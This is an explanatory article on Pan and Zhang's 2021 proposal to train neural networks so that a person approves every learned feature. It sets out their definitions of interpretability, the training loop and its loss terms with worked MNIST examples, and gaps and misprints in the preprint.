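# Training Neural Networks So That People Approve Every Learned Feature

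## What is a learned feature, and why ask a person about it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the wanted answers. The network computes intermediate results between the input and the answer. A learned feature is the input pattern that one of these results responds to after training. Ordinary training doesn't check whether that pattern means anything to a person. In their May 2021 preprint, *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, the machine-learning researchers Weishen Pan and Changshui Zhang proposed adding this check to training. The computer trains a layer of the network, a person picks out the features that make sense, and training continues until only such features remain.

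There are practical reasons to want networks that people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, stresses that it is hard to convince people to use machine-learning models in practice, and treats interpretability as a key factor. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, people who work on AI safety also worry that engineers who understand part of a network cannot always predict how the whole will behave.

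### One handwritten "4"

Our example is a greyscale image of a handwritten "4" from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To the computer, the image is a 28-by-28 grid of 784 numbers, with 0 for blank paper and 1 for full ink. The network has the same outline as the one Pan and Zhang trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers (stages of computation between the image and the answer) followed by an output stage.

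The first hidden layer has ten units, and each unit outputs one feature. In an image network, a unit is usually a channel, meaning a small grid of weights (here 5 by 5) that slides across the image. Networks with such channels are called convolutional. At each position, the computer multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the grid by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. For example, one channel might have a weight of 1 all along its middle row and −0.25 in the other twenty places. If pen strokes are one pixel wide, the sum is 5 when the middle row lies along the crossbar of the "4", and 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 over the upright stroke. Blank paper and solid patches of ink also give 0. The layer turns any negative sum into 0, which is called rectification. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the channel's feature map, which is bright along the crossbar and dark almost everywhere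 else. Anyone who looked at a few such maps would say that the channel detects horizontal lines.

If the window stays inside the image, it has 24 by 24 positions. The layer keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so the feature map shrinks to 12 by 12. The second hidden layer has twenty channels, and their windows cover all ten of the first layer's feature maps at once, so a channel can respond to a combination, such as a horizontal line that meets an upright one. The second layer produces twenty 4-by-4 maps, or 320 numbers. The output stage computes a weighted sum of these numbers as the score for each digit, then converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the classification output, which might be 0.60 for "4", 0.30 for "9" and much less for each of the other digits. The whole network has about 8,500 adjustable numbers and thirty hidden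 units.

Those numbers start out random, and the computer improves them using a training loss, a formula that scores how bad an answer is. The usual loss for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51, and 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss. It then shifts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process over many thousands of images.

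### Why labels alone do not produce features with names

The loss depends only on the ten final probabilities and the correct digit. The image's label is just "4", with no information about crossbars. So two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, however different they are inside.

For example, suppose one unit outputs *h*, the amount of horizontal stroke in an image, and another outputs *v*, the amount of vertical stroke. A second network might instead have units that output *h* + *v* and *h* − *v*. It can compute every score the first network can, because *h* is half the sum of the two new outputs and *v* is half their difference. But a person would immediately name the first network's units, and would probably be puzzled by "horizontal minus vertical". Rectification complicates such exact exchanges because it sets negative values to zero, but it doesn't reward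 features that people can name.

Pan and Zhang make the same point about purposes. People recognise a digit by the directions and positions of its strokes, whereas training fits a relation between inputs and outputs in whatever way lowers the loss. They suspected that this difference also partly explains why models are fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Such changes hardly ever fool people.

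Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated patterns and so seem impossible to name. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such units make it harder to read a network piece by piece. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between units, but a connection from a "cat or car" unit is hard to make sense of. Many researchers concluded that single units were the wrong thing to look at, and turned to larger components or to auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity in other terms.

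Researchers have recently begun to dispute how common true polysemanticity is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the start-up Goodfire, re-examined the cat-and-car unit and suggested that it might be detecting one thing, a V shape or pointed objects generally. The unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In an essay that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". On this account, most units with a range of meanings started with one central pattern and expanded to neighbouring ones. The rival account, superposition, is that networks pack unrelated patterns into one unit because the patterns rarely occur together.

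In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. For the more recent Qwen3-32B, the figure is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. As thezvi points out, these figures don't all measure the same quantity on the same scale, so they don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90%. Hindustan Times also reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, cautions that people may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it.

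The V-shape story is both encouraging and worrying for a method that lets a person accept or reject units. It suggests that networks offer more usable features than researchers believed in 2021. But it also means that a competent person could have looked at that unit in 2020, seen cats and cars, and rejected a good detector of pointed shapes.

### Explaining, prescribing or judging

Most work on the problem explains the network after training, without changing how it is trained. Some techniques, such as LIME and SHAP, approximate the model's behaviour using only its inputs and outputs. Others examine the units inside the network. Network Dissection, as *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes it, takes a set of images in which people have marked where each concept from a fixed list appears, and compares those marks with the places where a unit is active. The score is the area of overlap divided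 by the total area that either one covers. If a unit is active on 40 pixels, the concept "horizontal line" covers 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. A 2020 version uses another model to mark the images, but that model must itself be trained on densely labelled images.

People must supply this method with a list of concepts and many marked images. It can't recognise a pattern missing from the list, even one a person would spot in seconds. A unit that matches no concept stays in the network and still contributes to the answers. *Concept-Monitor* applies this kind of labelling during training so that researchers can follow how units change, rather than to judge which units should stay.

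Rudin and colleagues distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model, and criticize review papers for failing to keep the two apart. The distinction is real, but designing an interpretable model also depends on explanation. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) uses "evidence" to mean anything one can extract from a model, such as its weights or outputs, and evidence has no meaning until somebody interprets it. The feature map of the "4" is evidence. "It detects horizontal lines" is an interpretation, and it comes from a person or from labels that people made. An interpretable model still needs this interpretation, but its design gives people a chance to change the model when interpretation fails.

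A concept bottleneck model builds in the interpretation from the start. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. For digits, the list might contain "horizontal stroke", "upright stroke" and "closed loop", and the training loss would penalize wrong concepts as well as wrong digits. This design lets a person correct a concept and have the network recompute its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists refinements, including systems that store users' corrections for later predictions and systems that request help only with the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain.

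This approach requires many labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so labelling each one for just five concepts takes 300,000 judgements, and the dataset comes with no stroke annotations. Somebody must also know in advance which concepts are enough to tell the digits apart, and a poor list can reduce accuracy. The constraint also applies to only one layer. The network must predict "horizontal stroke" correctly, but the layers below may compute that prediction using units that nobody has examined.

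In Pan and Zhang's approach, the network learns features first, and a person then looks at their feature maps on a set of images and decides which are meaningful. The person doesn't need a list of concepts and doesn't label any images. For the small network above, the person makes thirty judgements in one pass over the hidden layers. The total will be higher, because the computer must retrain rejected units and the person must judge them again. The computer fixes the weights of accepted units while the others keep learning. The person reviews every hidden layer in turn, whereas a concept bottleneck leaves out all the layers beneath it. However, the person doesn't check how a unit behaves on images they never saw, or judge the individual weights that combine accepted features into later ones.

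Rewarding a measurable stand-in for interpretability takes far less effort than asking people. Sparsity is a popular choice because a model with few quantities active at once is presumably easier to follow. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) put people directly into the search for a good model and designed the search to need as few user studies as possible. They found trends towards different stand-ins on different datasets. If that holds generally, no single formula can replace people, who would still be needed to find out which one suits the task. Lage and colleagues evaluated each model as a whole, whereas Pan and Zhang ask for a verdict on every unit, which is more detailed and requires a different kind of judgement.

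### The standing of the 2021 preprint

The evidence for the method is thin, because Pan and Zhang tested it on only two small sets of digit images, MNIST and a set of MNIST 1s, 4s and 7s that they colored red, green or blue. Their largest network has thirty hidden units, as in the example above, and GPT-2 XL has about ten thousand times as many. They write that the definition and the training procedure can serve many kinds of task and model, but they did not test them on photographs or text.

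The preprint also contains no user study. A person's judgement is central to the procedure, but Pan and Zhang do not report how many people judged the features, how long the work took, or whether a second person would have accepted the same units. This matters less for the painted digits, where anyone can see that the relevant patterns are three colours and two directions of line, than for MNIST, which has no such obvious set of correct patterns.

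Nobody appears to have published a replication or an extension of the training loop to other data. Later work on interpretable networks has mostly relied on concept labels or the analysis of finished models. The mathematical definition that opens the preprint did not become a standard either. Four years later, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still criticized the field for failing to agree on what interpretability is, and cited a 2023 claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

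## What does it mean for every part of a network to be interpretable?

Pan and Zhang define interpretability as agreement between two information-processing systems, A and B, where A understands B. They care about the case where A is a person and B is a neural network, but the definition covers any pair.

When only the final outputs are visible, B is δ-interpretable by A on an input if A can also process that input and the two outputs differ by less than δ (delta), a small positive number chosen in advance. For plain numbers, the difference is the ordinary distance between them. For lists of probabilities, Pan and Zhang suggest cross-entropy, of which the usual training loss is a special case. However, the cross-entropy between two identical lists is usually above zero. If A and B both assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible digits, it is 0.90, so two perfectly matched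 systems would fail any strict test. Subtracting the value for a perfect match fixes this.

If the intermediate results are visible, they must also agree. B is δ-interpretable by A on an input if each of B's results matches, within δ, a result that A produces on the way to its output, and the matches occur in the same order. A may have extra steps that match nothing in B.

Both conditions concern a single input. To describe a whole system, Pan and Zhang use u, the share of B's inputs on which the condition holds.

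### A small example

Suppose a tiny network processes a handwritten digit in three steps, each producing a number from 0 to 1: the amount of horizontal stroke, how clearly two strokes cross, and the probability that the digit is a 4. Suppose we could also read the same three numbers from a person's mind. The table gives made-up differences between the person's numbers and the network's for five images.

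| Image | Horizontal stroke | Crossing | Probability of "4" | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

An image passes if its largest gap is below δ. With δ = 0.2, four of the five images pass, so u = 0.8. With δ = 0.1, u falls to 0.4, and with δ = 0.05 it falls to 0.2. Lowering δ can never raise u, because an image that passes a strict limit also passes a looser one. If we compared only the outputs, all five images would pass at δ = 0.1. On image 5 the network gives almost the same answer as the person, but its value for the horizontal stroke is far from the person's.

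The example works because all the numbers run from 0 to 1. Real feature maps have no fixed scale. Multiplying every first-layer output by ten and dividing the weights that receive those outputs by ten would leave the network's answers the same but change the gaps in the first layer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* avoids this problem with an explicit translation between the model's quantities and the user's. A translation is sound only if it preserves which objects a word applies to, so "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". Pan and Zhang compare the two systems' values directly, so their δ has a clear meaning only if both systems use the same scale.

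### Why the relation runs one way

B is interpretable by A if every step in B has a match in A, even if A has extra steps. Suppose a person recognises a "4" by noticing an upright line, then a corner, then a crossing, while a network computes only the upright line and the crossing. The network is interpretable by the person, who has a match for both of its steps. The reverse is not true, because the network has no match for the corner.

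*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of one-way understanding. Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and he is too hot. With the wheel at 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. He learns to translate the wheel and display into heat and comfort, which is enough to predict what the thermostat will do. He doesn't need to translate comfort back into the thermostat's variables.

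An awkward consequence of the one-way relation is that a network becomes easier to "understand" when people observe less of it. If they record only the final output, there are no intermediate steps to match. So "every part" means every part that someone has chosen to observe. Pan and Zhang observe each unit's output, but not the separate products that the unit adds up.

### Putting a person in the place of A

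Pan and Zhang call a network a completely human-interpretable model if a person can interpret each of its observed results in this step-by-step sense. Ideally u would be 1 and δ would be 0, though they accept a small positive δ. Read literally, the definition rules out δ = 0, since no gap is smaller than zero. To show that a network qualifies, someone would have to find a way for a person to recognise the images using steps that match the network's on almost every image.

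They conclude that nobody can do this in practice. People have many ways to recognise a "4". One person might see a "∠" with an upright stroke crossing it, and another might see an upright stroke and a "+". The number of ways may be infinite, and people don't notice all of them, since they often recognise a digit at a glance. Nobody can describe the space of possible ways well enough for a computer to search it, and too little is known about human recognition to write even one of them down as formulas. Asking people may not help either. Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people may use one process to decide and another to explain their decisions.

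The number of possible images is a less serious obstacle than the lack of a written specification of the person to compare the network with. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* argues that checking agreement on every input is intractable, and even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. But u is a proportion, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. If 1,000 randomly chosen images all passed, one could be 95% confident that u was above 0.997 for images from the same source.

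Pan and Zhang therefore replace the comparison by asking the user whether each unit matches a meaningful concept. The concept can be something with a name, such as a dog's head, or just a visible pattern. The computer never calculates δ or u for a person. It uses them only to compare new units with stored detectors of features a user accepted earlier.

### What the question to the user leaves out

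A feature can look meaningful to people without matching a step they take themselves. Suppose a unit responds to the blank margin to the left of a digit. A user would see what the unit does and might well accept it, but people don't normally use the left margin to tell a "4" from a "9".

The definition also requires all the network's steps on an image to match a single human route. A user who answers the question one unit at a time could accept a "∠" unit and a "+" unit in the same network, although each belongs to a different way of seeing a "4". The user's answers also don't show whether a unit meets the numerical standard, because a unit that responds twice as strongly to a faint line as to a dark one may still look like a line detector on a coloured map.

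The question also doesn't establish that the network relies on the pattern. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents something, such as a horizontal line. First, the activity must carry information about the line. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. Third, inserting activity from an image with a line must be able to make the network treat an image without one as if it had one. Looking at feature maps mainly provides evidence about the first criterion, so a perfect line detector would pass even if the next layer ignored it by giving it a weight of zero.

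Still, the stricter standard isn't obviously the better goal. People can follow a proof they would never have found, and they can understand a rule for recognising digits that they don't use themselves. To inspect a network, a user needs to know what each unit responds to and what the network does with that response, but the network doesn't have to imitate the user. On this view, the main weakness of the question is that it covers only what a unit responds to.

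### Agreement without understanding

Two networks end up identical if they start from the same random numbers and train on the same images in the same order, with no other randomness. Each is completely interpretable by the other, however small δ is, even if no person understands either of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar result. Under its definition, a circuit (a working part of a network) always counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

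Pan and Zhang could reply that their relation always specifies an observer, and that it has its everyday meaning only when the observer is a person. I find this convincing for two networks, but it doesn't justify the version that compares only outputs. Most people read digits correctly, so any accurate and confident classifier would be interpretable by them on nearly every image, whatever happened inside it. Only a comparison of intermediate steps could separate the interpretable classifiers from the rest.

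In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues likewise conclude that a user's ability to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. They add that the model should discard irrelevant detail, that its variables should mean the same to the user as they do in the model, and that its calculations should have a form the user can reason about. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

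### Networks that are right where people are wrong

Suppose a person misreads 3 of every 100 digits, and a network gets those three right. Their outputs differ on those digits, so u cannot be higher than 0.97. Retraining the network to copy the person's mistakes would make it more interpretable by this measure, even though it would also make it less accurate. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks.

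AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the standard example of such a model. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move was based on a general concept that people had not thought of and still do not understand. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines improve.

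One answer is that people can learn new concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, checked that they were absent from human games, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them. All four then did better than their baseline. So what people can understand isn't fixed, although we can infer little from four elite players about what an ordinary user could learn from a set of feature maps.

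Another answer is to measure the improvement itself. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) had already used the term "δ-interpretability" for something quite different. Its δ is an upper limit on a learner's error after the learner receives information from a procedure, as a fraction of the error before. If a doctor's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, the procedure is 0.6-interpretable for that doctor, and a lower number is better. A model that outperforms people can score very well on this measure. But the doctor may have learned one useful rule and know nothing about the rest of the model, so the measure can't replace a check on every unit.

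I think the best repair is to let A, which the network has to agree with, be the person's mental model of the network rather than their own way of reading digits. Someone who knows that a network confuses slanted 7s with 1s can predict its answer without sharing it. Under this definition, a network is no less interpretable for being right more often than the person. Pan and Zhang's question to the user already partly does this, because a user can accept every unit in a network that reads digits better than they do.

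### Clear units in an unclear whole

Lipton distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For some simple models, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton notes that people have none of these forms of transparency.

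Pan and Zhang aim for decomposability, and only for units. Their MNIST network is far from simulatable, because classifying one image requires about 467,000 multiplications, which would take a person more than five days at one per second without a break. Their method also doesn't guarantee where training will end up.

A person can understand each part of a network without understanding how the parts work together. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with two inputs whose output is high when exactly one of them is on. A student who can reason only in weighted sums cannot follow it. Since each input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, the student expects both together to raise it to 2, but the model gives 0. A researcher who can add a correction for the case where both are on can follow the model. The meaning of a weight can also depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example,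 the weight that connects vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that if someone divides a model into the wrong parts, the description of each part can be correct while the whole remains unexplained.

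Pan and Zhang have a reasonable defence, because the user judges more than one layer. If the second layer combined lines in a bizarre way, its feature maps would probably look bizarre too, and the user could reject those units. But a combination can look right on the displayed images for the wrong reasons, and the user has no later layer of units through which to check the final weighted sum.

A network is also easier to interpret if only a few parts matter at a time. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* describes a thermostat with 365 knobs, which would overwhelm a user without a light showing which single knob is active that day. Showing a user only the units that contribute most to one answer has a similar effect, as long as the remaining units contribute little in total.

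Gauderis and colleagues propose a more demanding solution, in which a description of a part must let someone reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. "A mathematical function" fails this test because it describes every unit. "Detects horizontal lines" probably fails too, because it doesn't specify how strongly the unit responds to a short, faint or slightly tilted line. Pan and Zhang's method doesn't require users to write descriptions.

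### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Chenhao Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to judge how well a unit matches a concept without modelling human thought. It treats a concept as the set of inputs the concept applies to, and a unit as the set of inputs that activate the unit. Suppose 30 of 100 images contain a horizontal line. A unit that is active on 50 images, including all 30, *detects* the concept. To *separate* it, the unit must be active on those 30 and no others. To *approximate* it, the unit must also stay close to the concept on inputs unlike any in the dataset, with the total error below a set limit.

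A user who looks at a sample of feature maps can judge detection and separation on that sample, but not approximation, which matters when someone feeds the network unusual or deliberately altered images.

The framework also distinguishes looking for a unit that matches a given concept from looking for a concept that matches a given unit. The two searches can give different answers. For example, a search for "tiger" might find a unit that is active on every picture of a tiger but also on every car. Pan and Zhang's user always starts from the unit. On this account, a unit is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary, because whether the set of inputs that activate the cat-and-car unit counts as one concept depends on whether people have a word for it.

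Zhang and colleagues tested how often such sets match human ones in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They used 36 sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as many features, few of them active at once. The human concepts were the first letters of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The selected feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of the combinations of autoencoder and letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Judging a feature from a limited sample can therefore mislead, although letters in a language model are very different from strokes in a digit classifier. The comparison also records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

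Another of their experiments is a problem for any method that accepts features one by one. They made artificial data in which one concept was a cluster of points surrounded by other clusters. The best single feature matched the concept poorly, scoring 0.405. Requiring seven features to be active together raised the score to 0.887, because each one excluded different neighbouring clusters. A user who judged those seven features separately might have rejected them all.

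## How does the training loop work, step by step?

The loop gives rejected units further chances to learn something recognisable. Pan and Zhang considered a simpler plan, in which the computer trains the network once and a person picks out the good units, but they worried that a single run would produce too few.

### Training one layer

Take the MNIST network again, with ten units in its first hidden layer and twenty in its second. The user has accepted none of them yet. For the first hidden layer, the loop runs as follows:

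1. The computer trains this layer and all later layers together, without changing any accepted units.
2. The computer shows the user the feature maps of every unaccepted unit on a set of sample images.
3. The user picks the units that match a meaningful concept, and the computer freezes their weights.
4. If the user accepted at least one unit in this round and some are still unaccepted, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise it moves to the next layer and freezes this one.

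The second hidden layer goes through the same steps. The output stage doesn't, so the user never judges it.

In the first round, all 8,490 of the network's adjustable numbers can change. Each first-layer unit has 26 of them: the 25 weights in its grid and a constant that it adds to every sum. If the user accepts six of these units, the computer freezes their 156 numbers and keeps training the other 8,334. Each second-layer unit has 251 numbers, because its window covers all ten first-layer maps. If the user accepts all thirty units, 5,280 numbers are frozen and only the 3,210 in the output stage can still change.

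Later layers have to train along with the current one because the labels apply only to the network's final answer. Without the later layers, there would be no way to measure whether a first-layer unit helps distinguish a "4" from a "9". The later layers' weights are provisional at this stage, and the user judges each layer's units only when the loop reaches that layer.

The loop works through the layers in order, from the image to the output, which keeps the user's verdicts valid. Suppose the user accepted a second-layer detector of "∠" while the first layer was still training. The detector's own weights would stay fixed, but its inputs would change, and it might end up detecting something else. With every earlier layer frozen, an accepted unit always produces the same feature map for the same image. The network can still change how it uses that map, because the weights that carry the unit's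 output forward belong to the next layer and keep training.

### The loss and what each part prevents

In step 1 the computer minimises a sum of three terms:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.8 × sparsity penalty + 0.1 × correlation penalty

For digits, the prediction loss is the usual one. It prevents the layer from filling up with tidy patterns that are useless for the task.

The sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of all the layer's outputs over all the images, then divides by the number of images and by the number of unaccepted units. It prevents units from responding weakly to almost everything. The penalty pushes a value of 0.01 towards zero as hard as it pushes a value of 5, so training removes weak responses that barely help prediction and keeps strong, useful ones. Pan and Zhang hoped this would produce patterns that are easier to tell apart.

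The network can also lower this penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all of a layer's outputs and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. Pan and Zhang don't mention a limit on weight size that would prevent this.

The correlation penalty prevents new units from copying accepted ones. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when two units rise and fall together in exact proportion. The penalty is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of one accepted and one unaccepted unit. For example, if a layer has one accepted unit, A, and two unaccepted units, B and C, and each gives a single number per image, the penalty is the average of the absolute correlation between A and B and that between A and C.

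| Image | A (accepted) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All three units have an average of 2. Subtracting it gives −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for A, then −2, 0, −1, 1, 2 for B, and 2, −2, 0, 1, −1 for C. Multiplying A's numbers by B's, image by image, and adding the products gives 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. For A and C the sum is −4 + 2 + 0 + 1 − 2 = −3. To turn these sums into correlations, we divide each by the square root of the product of the two units' sums of squares, which is 10 because each unit's squares add up to 10. The correlation is 0.9 between A and B, and −0.3 between A and C.

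The penalty is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, which adds 0.06 to the loss. The correlation of −0.5 between B and C doesn't count, because the user has accepted neither. Without the absolute values, C's negative correlation with A would partly cancel B's positive one, and the network could offset the penalty for a near-copy of A by adding a near-opposite. The easiest way to lower the penalty is to change B, which is almost a copy of A.

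In the same toy layer, the outputs add up to 30, so the sparsity penalty is 30/(5 × 2) = 3. This adds 2.4 to the loss. A third of that comes from A, which is frozen, so training can't reduce that part.

In an image network, each unit outputs a grid of values per image. Pan and Zhang join all of a unit's values over the dataset into one list, then correlate the units' lists. A first-layer MNIST unit with a 12-by-12 map has 144 values per image, or 8.64 million over the 60,000 training images. Pan and Zhang don't say whether every step uses all of these values or estimates the correlation from small batches.

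### Copies and dead units

The penalty does not prevent all copies. It is off in the first round, when there are no accepted units to compare with, so two units can learn the same pattern and the user can accept both. The same can happen in later rounds between two unaccepted units.

If the computer compares maps cell by cell, it can also miss a shifted copy. Suppose we move the row of positive weights in a horizontal-line detector by two pixels. The new unit responds to the same crossbar, but the bright cells in its map are one cell away from those in the old map, so the correlation between the two maps is low. A user would immediately recognise both units as horizontal-line detectors.

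The penalty also becomes weak in the middle of the process, because it is an average over pairs. A layer of twenty units with ten accepted has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one accepted and one new unit. If one new unit becomes an exact copy of an accepted unit and no other correlation changes, the loss rises by at most 0.1/100 = 0.001. Giving the correct digit a probability of 0.98 rather than 1 adds about 0.02 to the loss, so a copy that improves prediction even slightly can reduce the total loss.

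The sparsity penalty changes in the opposite way because it is divided by the number of unaccepted units. The last unaccepted unit in a layer of twenty is therefore pushed towards zero twenty times as strongly as each unit was in the first round. This could turn it into a dead unit, which outputs zero for every image. A dead unit has a sparsity penalty of zero, and its correlation with other units is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Rectification keeps its output at zero when its weights change slightly, so training gets no signal about how to make it active again.

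Later work on related losses treats copies and dead units as separate problems. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained a single layer without labels, using one penalty against copies and another against dead units. The first covers every pair of units, and the second grows without limit as a unit's output approaches a constant. Oursland found that each penalty prevented the problem it targeted. Pan and Zhang's loss has no equivalent of the penalty against dead units.

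The recent loss most similar to Pan and Zhang's is probably the one that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used in *AlignSAE* for a sparse autoencoder attached to the language model GPT-2. It has the same kind of sparsity penalty, and it penalises correlation between features reserved for named concepts and all the other features. Yang and colleagues want to keep information about a concept such as "birth city" from leaking out of its reserved feature, whereas Pan and Zhang want the remaining units to find something new. Yang and colleagues also square the correlations, so reducing a correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the loss more than reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1. With absolute values, both reductions lower it equally. Squaring seems better suited to removing near-copies, which are what a user would notice.

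### Mistakes in the preprint

Pan and Zhang's printed definition of the correlation penalty has its two cases swapped. It sets the penalty to zero when the set of accepted units is *not* empty and uses the formula otherwise. A loop programmed this way would fail in the first round, because the formula divides by the number of accepted units, which is zero at that point. In every later round, when the penalty is needed, it would be zero. Their explanation makes clear that the penalty is meant to push new units away from accepted ones, so it should be zero only while there are no accepted units.

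One line of the printed algorithm also maximises the loss, which would train the network to give wrong answers. Pan and Zhang correctly write elsewhere that training minimises it. The same line of the algorithm refers to the equation for the correlation penalty alone, when it should refer to the weighted total. I see no reason to think their own program contained these mistakes, since a network trained to maximise its loss would not recognise digits well.

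### What happens to units the user never accepts?

The gaps in the description are harder to fix than the misprints. Pan and Zhang don't say who judged the units, how many sample images the user sees, or how many rounds they ran. A reader could choose reasonable values for a new experiment, but couldn't tell how closely it repeated the original. Pan and Zhang also don't say whether a rejected unit continues from its current weights or restarts from random ones, which could matter a lot. If training has already settled, little except the correlation penalty would change a unit that continues from its current weights, whereas a unit that restarts could learn a different pattern.

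The most serious omission concerns a layer that ends with some units unaccepted. This can happen because the loop leaves a layer as soon as a round adds no accepted units. In the extreme case, the user rejects all ten first-layer units in the first round, and the loop leaves that layer after ten questions with none accepted.

The algorithm as printed never removes the rejected units, and the next stage freezes all earlier layers as they are. If the user accepted eight of the ten first-layer units, the other two would still feed into the second layer, and every unit there could use them. The network would then contain units that a person had looked at and found meaningless, so it would not meet Pan and Zhang's definition of a completely human-interpretable model, although that is what they call the algorithm's output.

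Alternatively, the computer could delete the two rejected units. The user would then have approved every remaining hidden unit, and the claim about "every component" would be true of the hidden layers, to the extent that approval shows interpretability. But the network would lose whatever those units contributed to its answers.

The computer would have to delete first-layer units before moving on to the second layer. If it deleted them after the user had judged the second layer, the second-layer maps would change and the user's verdicts would no longer apply. After the last hidden layer, the output stage would need another round of training to adjust to the missing units, but the printed algorithm ends with the user's answers and doesn't include one.

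A third possibility is to keep asking until the user accepts everything. This would make the claim true without deleting anything, but the process might never end, and it would pressure the user to accept doubtful units. Pan and Zhang don't state the rule that determines whether the procedure gives a fully approved network, a smaller fully approved network, or a partly approved one. Their published feature maps show which result they got for the five units of the coloured-digit network, but for MNIST they published only a selection of the maps.

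*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a related method that avoids the problem by design. The paper works with medical records, and each concept is a list of diagnosis and prescription codes. The user starts each list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety" for the concept "anxiety". The computer then proposes further codes one at a time and adds only those the user accepts, even if a rejected code would have improved the predictions.

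In this method, a proposal has no effect until the user accepts it, so the model only ever contains items the user has approved. Pan and Zhang's units are already part of the network when the user first sees them, so a rejection requires further action. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested their loop only with simulated users, who accepted any code on a list prepared in advance. The test therefore shows that the bookkeeping works, but not how well real people would answer.

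### How many questions does the user answer?

Count one question for each unit the user sees in each round. In a layer of *K* units, the first round has *K* questions. Any round that isn't the last must add at least one accepted unit, so each new round has at least one question fewer than the round before. The longest possible sequence is therefore

*K* + (*K* − 1) + ... + 2 + 1 = *K*(*K* + 1)/2.

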